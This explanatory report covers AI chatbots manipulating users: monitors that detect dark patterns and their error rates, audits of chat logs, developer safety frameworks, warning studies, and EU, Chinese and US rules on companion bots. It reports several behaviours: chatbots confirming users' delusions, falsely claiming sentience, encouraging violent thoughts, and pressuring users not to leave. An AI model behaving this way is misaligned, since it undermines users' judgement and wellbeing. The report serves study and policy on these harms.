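A monitor is a second program that reads a conversation as it happens. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, built one that appears beside the chat as a cartoon dog and barks when it detects any of five dark patterns. It runs separately from the chatbot, so the chatbot's company doesn't have to police itself, but another party may be able to read private conversations. The researchers chose an openly available model partly so that a later version could run on the user's own device.

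Each person in the experiment received 28 replies from a chatbot, whose script called for manipulation in ten of them. On average, the monitor missed 1.3 of those ten and flagged 4.4 of the other 18. Some of these apparent errors may have been correct judgments, because the chatbot didn't always follow the script. About two-thirds of the flags were on replies that were supposed to be manipulative. That share would probably be lower in ordinary use, because such replies made up more than a third of the total in the experiment and are probably far less common elsewhere.

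Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 is manipulative, and that a monitor catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. In 100,000 conversations, the results would be:

| | Manipulative | Not manipulative |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 4,995 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 94,905 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 flags (1.8%) are correct. Catching every manipulative conversation would raise that share only to 2.0%, while cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.1% would raise it to 47%. Sending every flagged conversation to a second monitor with the same error rates would raise it to about 24%, but only if the two monitors made their mistakes independently, which two language models trained on similar text probably wouldn't.

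A 5% false alarm rate is a fair assumption for current technology. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) reports that its detector wrongly flagged 2.7% of ordinary conversations. The rate was 6.6% on 76 harmless conversations that resembled the start of a scam, such as a message to a wrong number. Manipulation is arguably harder to recognise than a scam, since a scammer eventually has to ask for something.

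The harm from false alarms depends on what happens after a conversation is flagged. If it goes to a human reviewer, the reviewer wastes time on 4,995 harmless chats, and the company reads private conversations needlessly. If the system ends the conversation, it interrupts thousands of people who were getting honest help.

### Audits of real conversations

An audit of real chats found a rate close to one in 1,000 for a related problem. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic. One AI model discarded irrelevant conversations and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on several risks. The most common severe risk, found in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, was that the user would come away with a distorted picture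 of reality.

The audit looked for conversations that could harm a user's judgement, whether or not anyone was manipulating the user. The usual mechanism was sycophancy. In some conversations, users described being stalked by relatives or intelligence agencies, and Claude answered with words such as "CONFIRMED". Users often asked for this kind of reassurance and built on it. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle were rated moderate or severe on at least one risk, compared with under 1% of those about software.

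In 0.048% of conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief. They consider this a lower limit, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice rarely go back to tell it.

The rating model came within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time. This is a lenient test because there are only four levels, and a "severe" rating counts as a match for a "moderate" one. Severe ratings are so rare that even a tiny error rate matters. If the model wrongly rated one in every 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076% of conversations rated severe.

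*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* instead studied people who said a chatbot had harmed them. Nineteen users or their families supplied 391,562 messages, which a language model labelled with 28 codes. Its labels agreed with those of human annotators almost as well as the annotators agreed with each other. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and 21.2% misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases.

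These logs cover many conversations with the same person, so they can show how a belief grows over time. But they come only from people who were harmed. Many users may receive the same flattery without becoming deluded, and researchers would need logs from both groups to find out what distinguishes them.

### Slow influence and selective truth

Suppose a companion chatbot makes one mildly unkind remark a week about a user's sister. Any of these remarks could have come from a friend. If each one lowered the user's trust in her sister by half a point on a 100-point scale, and the effects added up, her trust would fall by 26 points in a year. A monitor that read one conversation at a time would find nothing worth flagging.

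A monitor with the whole year's record might notice that all 52 remarks were critical of the user's sister. It couldn't tell whether she deserved them, or how the user's feelings would have changed without the chatbot. Privacy rules make even that record hard to get, and they limited Sharma and colleagues to single transcripts. The company could randomly give some users a different version of the chatbot and compare the two groups a year later. This would show the average effect, but not which users the chatbot had turned against their families.

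A true but selective account, like the advice that led Elena to buy a fitness tracker, is hard to flag for a different reason. A monitor would need information about the monthly fee the chatbot left out, a way to determine that the fee mattered to her and, ideally, information about the commission. Every answer leaves out most of what is true, so a monitor that flagged omissions without this information would flag nearly every answer.

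An auditor with access to the product could test for this kind of selection by asking Elena's question several hundred times, with the commission attached first to one tracker and then to the other. If the answers omitted the fee only when the tracker that charged it also paid the commission, that would be good evidence of a hidden aim, though no single transcript would prove it.

### How developers treat the risk

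Google DeepMind (2025) updated its Frontier Safety Framework to add a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation, a threshold meant to identify models that could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (Axios, 2025) reports that the threshold covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts". Google DeepMind (2026) calls the threshold "exploratory" and says that, as AI becomes part of everyday life, the company needs to know that people can't misuse AI in this way.

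That definition doesn't specify how large a change counts as substantial. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* lists manipulation under misuse, next to cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. That category fits a propagandist who exploits Gemini better than it fits a product that has learned to keep its own users talking. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis that dates this version to April 2026, describes the update as an improvement but notes that the framework still depends on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

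OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) no longer tracks persuasion. The original version tracked it as one of four risks, along with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models acting autonomously. The 2025 version tracks only three areas. In announcing the change, OpenAI wrote that "Persuasion risks will be handled outside the Preparedness Framework", through its published rules for how models should behave, limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

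Under the new framework, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Persuasion is clearly measurable, but it fits the last criterion less well. Most of the effect of a single conversation fades within months, though consequences such as an election result or a lost pension remain. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a research institute, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. Restrictions on campaigning can deter misuse, but they don't set a level of persuasiveness at which OpenAI would have to add safeguards before releasing a model.

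In October 2025, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. Tests that score a model's replies can detect when a chatbot encourages someone to give up their friends, but they can't show whether people come to depend on a chatbot whose replies all seem fine.

Anthropic includes a rule against manipulation in the constitution it uses to train Claude. Under the 2026 version, Claude should change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments and emotional appeals that are accurate and relevant. This rule is close to the standard of fit and relevance discussed earlier.

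A written rule may not be enough if training rewards something else. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which predicts which of two answers people would prefer and can supply the reward in training. Although it had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, it sometimes gave the higher score to the answer more likely to undermine the user's judgement. Real users also gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of undermining their judgement. The researchers suggest that training on short-term preferences may be the cause, but acknowledge that some people may simply want to defer to a chatbot.

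### Whether people can protect themselves

Labels seem to do little to counter manipulation. In the studies described earlier, telling people that an AI wrote a message didn't make it less persuasive, and a label that reveals a commercial motive may not work much better. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a shopping experiment in which fewer than a quarter of participants noticed that a chatbot was steering them towards sponsored products, and a "Sponsored" label made no clear difference.

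One study tested warnings and advance training on 150 people, who planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes tried to steer them. In one case, the chatbot warmly recommended a hotel that cost more and had worse reviews than another nearby. Some participants read a briefing about dark patterns beforehand, and others got warnings during the chat. The table shows how often each group of 30 followed the manipulative suggestions.

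| Type of help | Suggestions followed |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example of a dark pattern | 59.3% |
| Warning that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warning that people had to answer in writing | 63.0% |

Only the warning that people could dismiss made a statistically clear difference. Half of the people who got no help chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of those who got this warning. But the groups were small, and the briefings may well have helped too. The trial can't establish that warnings work better than briefings, or that requiring a written reply makes a warning less effective.

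People rarely noticed the manipulation, even with help. They could flag any message they found suspicious, but 80% of them flagged none of the manipulative ones. The dismissible warnings changed people's choices but didn't make them more likely to flag a message or to report dark patterns afterwards. Perhaps the warnings made people pause over each choice without convincing them that anything was wrong. That would be useful as long as people didn't also start rejecting good advice.

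There is better evidence that training helps with ordinary misinformation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people. Showing people weakened examples of misleading techniques made them better at telling reliable content from unreliable, without making them distrust everything. But in another set of studies, people who had learned to spot emotional manipulation were no better at telling true from false unless they were also reminded to think about accuracy. Most of this research used fixed messages such as social media posts, whereas a chatbot can mix one misleading suggestion into a long and mostly useful conversation.

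How well warnings work also depends on the accuracy of the monitor that triggers them. The monitor in this experiment flagged about a quarter of the replies that weren't supposed to be manipulative. At that rate, someone talking with an honest chatbot would get about seven warnings in 28 replies. People pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it, so they might be ignoring the warnings by the time a chatbot did try to manipulate them.

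## Laws and product rules that limit manipulation

Laws and product rules make the companies that build and run chatbots responsible for limiting manipulation, whereas warnings leave users to protect themselves. They usually require companies to disclose something, respond to a crisis or keep children out. The European Union and China go further and prohibit some manipulation, but their bans cover different practices.

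### The European Union's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited certain manipulative and exploitative AI systems since 2 February 2025, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. To show that a system breaks the first ban, Article 5(1)(a), a regulator has to establish four things:

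1. The system uses subliminal techniques, which work beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. People therefore take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. That decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

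The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission reads these words, but they don't bind the courts. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) describes examples from the draft guidelines, including text that flashes past too fast to notice and a chatbot that poses as someone's relative. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) explains that the guidelines contrast such techniques with "lawful persuasion", which is transparent and respects individual autonomy.

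A company can break the ban without wanting to harm anyone, because the second element covers effect as well as aim. The guidelines extend this to systems that learn manipulative techniques in training, for example because people rate those techniques highly. The ban could therefore cover a product like the therapy chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users.

The fourth element narrows the ban a great deal because process harm, the damage to someone's ability to deliberate, is never enough by itself. Physical, psychological and financial harm can count under the guidelines, depending partly on how severe and lasting it is.

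Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, whatever technique they use. The ban applies only if the system distorts behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. Under the guidelines, loneliness doesn't count as a specific social or economic situation, because anyone can experience it, but exploiting it may still break Article 5(1)(a).

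The EU also published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess their most capable models for four risks, including harmful manipulation. The code defines this as strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour that targets large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. Like Google DeepMind's threshold, this definition fits a propaganda campaign much better than a product that exploits individual mourners.

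### A deadbot that sells and a sound played during sleep

No court has ruled on either of these cases, so the verdicts here only apply the wording of the Act and the guidelines.

In the first case, a deadbot recommends tea to a grieving son without disclosing that the tea company paid for the recommendation. The technique is easy to establish, because the son hears an endorsement that his mother never made and isn't told the reason for it. Labeling the remark as an advertisement wouldn't necessarily make it lawful persuasion, because the Act's preamble also covers techniques that people know about but still can't control or resist.

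It would be harder to show that the deadbot changed his decision, because he may have liked the tea anyway. The company's sales records could help if they showed that mourners bought far more of the tea after hearing a deadbot recommend it than after seeing the same advertisement elsewhere. But that would be evidence about mourners on average, not about this man.

The case almost certainly doesn't involve significant harm, since a box of tea costs a few euros. If the deadbot persuaded him to put a €20,000 inheritance into a reckless investment, the harm would be significant. A subscription falls in between. At €50 a month, the price of the invented MaNana service, a son who couldn't bring himself to cancel would spend €6,000 in ten years. The preamble says that harm can accumulate over time, but it gives no figure.

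Article 5(1)(b) doesn't list grief as a vulnerability, and if loneliness is too common an experience to count, grief probably is too. An 80-year-old widow might qualify because of her age, and someone with prolonged grief disorder might qualify as disabled. But doctors can't diagnose that disorder until at least six months after a death, so a healthy man of 40 would have no protection under this provision in the first weeks, when he may need it most.

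The hidden payment would probably still be illegal. EU consumer law treats concealing a message's commercial purpose as misleading if doing so is likely to affect what people buy, even without significant harm. The labelled version is most likely to be allowed under both laws.

In the second case, a bedside device plays a snack company's jingle to a sleeping woman without her knowledge. This fits the word "subliminal" better than anything a chatbot says to someone awake, and the guidelines mention "dream-hacking" as an emerging technique. But the Act covers only AI systems. That probably includes a device that works out her stage of sleep from her breathing and chooses a sound to match, but it excludes one that plays a recording on a timer, even if the effect is the same.

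Harm is again the main obstacle. The snack experiment involved only choices between foods people liked about equally. A jingle for beer, played to someone trying to stay sober, would come much closer to significant harm, but the company could correctly reply that no experiment has shown a sleep cue causing a relapse.

Even if the woman had agreed to the jingles in return for a free subscription, the company would have to rely on the lack of harm, because Article 5 doesn't list consent as a defence. The preamble allows lawful psychological treatment, so the ban is unlikely to affect the man whose therapist uses a chord to treat his nightmares. Vocabulary recordings fall outside the ban because they don't distort any decision.

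### Other laws that might reach dream advertising

As Justine Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory points out, Article 9 of the EU's Audiovisual Media Services Directive bans subliminal techniques in commercial communications. The ban applies whether or not the technique causes harm. However, the directive only covers images, with or without sound, so it doesn't apply to sound-only advertisements, the kind an advertiser would play to someone whose eyes are closed.

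Marlan argues, without offering a precedent, that existing US law may already make dream advertising illegal. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive practices, and its guide for small businesses says it would be deceptive to embed subliminal messages "that could affect consumer behavior". But the guide adds that most experts don't think such messages work, so an advertiser could argue that a message with no effect deceives nobody.

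Privacy laws in Colorado and California protect neural data, meaning information obtained by measuring the activity of a person's nervous system. They would restrict what a company could do with recordings from a headband that reads a sleeper's brain waves. California's law leaves out anything inferred from other kinds of data, such as breathing. Both laws govern the use of information about the sleeper, so they would not restrict a speaker that plays a jingle without collecting any.

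In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology*, which addresses marketing to people in their sleep but is not binding. It covers neurotechnology, meaning tools that directly measure or alter the nervous system. A sleep headband fits that description, but an ordinary bedroom speaker, the device that sleep researchers worried about in their open letter, fits it poorly.

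### China's rules on human-like services

China's rules can apply without significant harm. Five government agencies issued them in April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), they cover services that simulate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide ongoing emotional interaction. A deadbot fits that description well. Customer service, work assistants and study tools don't, and neither does a jingle played to someone who is asleep.

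Article 8 has two bans that directly concern manipulation. One covers emotional manipulation that induces users to make unreasonable decisions against their legitimate interests. The tea deadbot might break it even if the son lost only a few yuan. The other covers sycophancy and dependence, but sources word it differently. In the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation and Latham & Watkins' summary, a provider must not pander to users excessively, induce dependence *and* damage their real relationships, so a regulator has to show that the user's relationships suffered. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) has "or" instead of "and", so excessive pandering alone could be enough to break the rule.

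Article 19 is much more precise. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not continue the conversation to keep her there. This would outlaw most of the manipulative replies to goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues collected. Talkie, one of the worst apps in their audit, is the international version of a Chinese app, Xingye, according to NDTV Profit's *Beijing Edict Leaves Chinese With Virtual Lovers Heartbroken*. The rules apply to services offered to the public in China, so the same company may still be free to pressure users abroad to stay.

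The draft banned services from simulating an older user's relatives or acquaintances, according to CTILS's *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI*. Article 15 of the final text calls only for guidance, prominent risk warnings and prompt help for older users. A 75-year-old widow can therefore still talk with a simulation of her husband. Minors, however, can't have virtual relatives or partners. That would rule out the deadbot of his mother that eight-year-old Sam uses in the invented story, even with his father's approval.

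### How New York and California compare

New York's law on AI companions and California's SB 243 took effect before China's rules but ask for less.

| | China | New York | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | 15 July 2026 | 5 November 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
| Telling users it is AI | Always | At the start, at most once a day, and every three hours | If a reasonable person could be misled; always for known minors |
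| Reminders about time | After every two hours of continuous use | None | Known minors: a break every three hours |
| Users in crisis | Provider must intervene and call an emergency contact | Provider must refer users at risk of suicide to crisis services | Similar, with a published protocol |
| Emotional manipulation | Banned | No specific ban | No specific ban |
| Penalties | Up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000); suspension | Up to $15,000 a day | Users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |

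Neither American law stops a deadbot from selling things or begging a user to stay. An early version of California's bill would have banned rewards at unpredictable intervals, which keep gamblers playing, but legislators removed that ban. New York's definition covers systems that remember earlier conversations, discuss personal matters and ask emotional questions unprompted, so a deadbot that never asked how the mourner was feeling could fall outside it.

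Xin Yanyan (2026) compares the two countries and attributes these differences to their assumptions about users. In Xin's account, American law rests on the assumption that people choose their artificial relationships rationally, and it intervenes only in emergencies such as suicide, whereas China's draft rules treated users as vulnerable and aimed to build social values into the product. The legal scholars Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026) criticise China's final rules for identifying vulnerable groups too crudely and want regulators to consider a user's mental state as well. That would help a recently bereaved man of 40, for example, since neither China's final rules nor the EU's list covers him as vulnerable.

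China's rules changed the country's biggest chatbots even though the fines are trivial for a large company. Tencent removed user-made characters from Yuanbao on 30 June 2026, and ByteDance and Alibaba set those in Doubao and Qwen to close on 15 July, according to Maynard's *China's Anthropomorphic-AI Rules and the Removal of Companion Chatbots*. Maynard also cites a claim by Shanghai's internet regulator that it removed more than 14,000 non-compliant companion characters in a separate campaign. In California, companies don't have to file their first annual reports on suicide prevention until July 2027.

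### Product rules and the evidence for them

Companies can adopt stricter rules than the law requires, and legislatures can make such rules compulsory. Very few of the proposed rules have been properly tested.

**Disclosure** is the most studied measure, but neither AI labels nor a "Sponsored" label clearly reduced people's susceptibility in the studies described earlier. It is still worth requiring, because nobody can consent to a paid recommendation without knowing about the payment, but it isn't enough to protect people on its own.

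**A ban on advertising through deadbots** is untested, but it would stop companies from earning money by having a simulated dead person promote products, and that benefit doesn't depend on psychology. It would also be easier to enforce than Article 5, because an inspector would need to find only a payment and an advertisement, rather than show that a decision was distorted and significant harm was involved. The rule would have to cover general-purpose chatbots. Hatherley and colleagues distinguish explicit deadbot services from covert ones such as Replika, which people can use to simulate the dead although the company doesn't sell it for that purpose.

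The only evidence for **usage limits** is anecdotal. In Global Times' *New regulations reshaping how people interact with AI companions* (2026), a student in Wuhan says the new pop-ups help her keep track of how long she has been chatting. She is one user, and the Chinese state owns the newspaper. A two-hour threshold also misses short daily sessions, the most likely pattern of deadbot use. A mourner who talked with a deadbot for 20 minutes every night would spend about 120 hours a year on it without ever seeing a reminder. Reminders triggered by total weekly use would work better.

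**Age limits** depend on knowing how old a user is. Some Chinese apps let users choose an adult or minor mode, and the Global Times reports that some minors have got around the safeguards. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chat after the suicide of a fourteen-year-old user. Poonsiriwong and colleagues thought the change was needed, but report that some users described it as "absolute hell". Governments are tightening these rules without waiting for trials. Britain has announced a minimum age of 18 for chatbots that offer sexualised or romantic companionship. In September 2026, China published further draft rules with fines of up to ten times a platform's income, open for comment until 17 October, according to Digital Trends' *China aims a total ban on AI companions*.

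**A planned ending** would give a deadbot or companion a fixed lifespan, or at least a proper farewell. Poonsiriwong and colleagues studied posts from five Reddit communities about AI companions and found that people who chose to end the relationship showed a greater sense of closure. Those who thought a change could be reversed got stuck trying to repair their companion. The people who chose to end the relationship may have done so because they were ready, in which case imposing an ending wouldn't have the same effect. The researchers designed a companion shaped like a small cloud whose limited life is clear from the start, but no major platform had built anything like it.

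The closures in China suggest that advance notice isn't enough. Yan Yongqi, a 19-year-old student who had exchanged 280,000 messages with a virtual boyfriend on Doubao, knew when he would disappear but had no say in the date. She told NDTV Profit it was like "being told the date of my lover's death". A trial could let some deadbot users choose when to stop and help them prepare, then compare them with users who received only a notice.

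A rule requiring **separate consent for night-time audio** would stop a device from playing anything to a sleeper unless she had agreed to that specific use, separately from the general terms and conditions. Nobody appears to have tested how well people understand such a request. Researchers could test this cheaply by asking users the next morning what they had agreed to hear, and why. The rule would also need to cover anyone else in the room.

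### Objections to stricter rules

One objection to rules against manipulation is that they are bound to reach too far, because nobody can define manipulation precisely. China's measures offer some support for this. They don't ban AI companions for adults, but vague words such as "excessively" give cautious companies a strong reason to shut features down, and the companies behind three of the largest chatbots removed custom characters for everyone. NDTV Profit reports that official guidance had also urged companies to remove characters that might foster unhealthy attachment.

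This is a good argument against vague rules, but it is much weaker against specific ones, such as requiring a service to stop when someone says goodbye or banning advertisements in deadbots. A company can tell whether it is complying with these rules, and a regulator doesn't have to decide how much affection for a machine is too much.

The other objection is that strict rules take something valuable from lonely and bereaved people. James Muldoon, in *Should AI be allowed to resurrect the dead?*, describes a Chinese woman, Roro, who made a chatbot of her late mother on Xingye. Their relationship had been difficult, so she wrote a gentler version of her mother, which she found healing. A London journalist, Lottie Hayton, tried the same with both her parents and found the results distressing. Muldoon wants rules on consent, limits on the use of dead people's data, and designs that put wellbeing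 ahead of engagement, but not a ban.

After the closures in China, Gamereactor's *Nye regler i Kina for å forby AI-følgesvenner for mindreårige* reported, second-hand, that users who had made bots of dead relatives said they had lost an important source of support. This is plausible, because most of the deadbot users interviewed for *Remember You* had relied on Doubao. Their distress is a real harm, though it doesn't prove that the bots were good for them, since people also suffer when they give up something harmful. The officials who caused this distress had no controlled trial showing that deadbots harm adults.

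Hatherley and colleagues note that some scholars would treat deadbots like medical devices, available only through a clinic. That would limit them to patients in therapy and exclude someone like Roro, who managed without a therapist. A ban on advertising wouldn't harm Roro, but it could affect someone like Bianca in the MaNana story, who chose the free version because she couldn't afford the subscription. Without advertising, she might have no deadbot unless a charity or health service paid for one.
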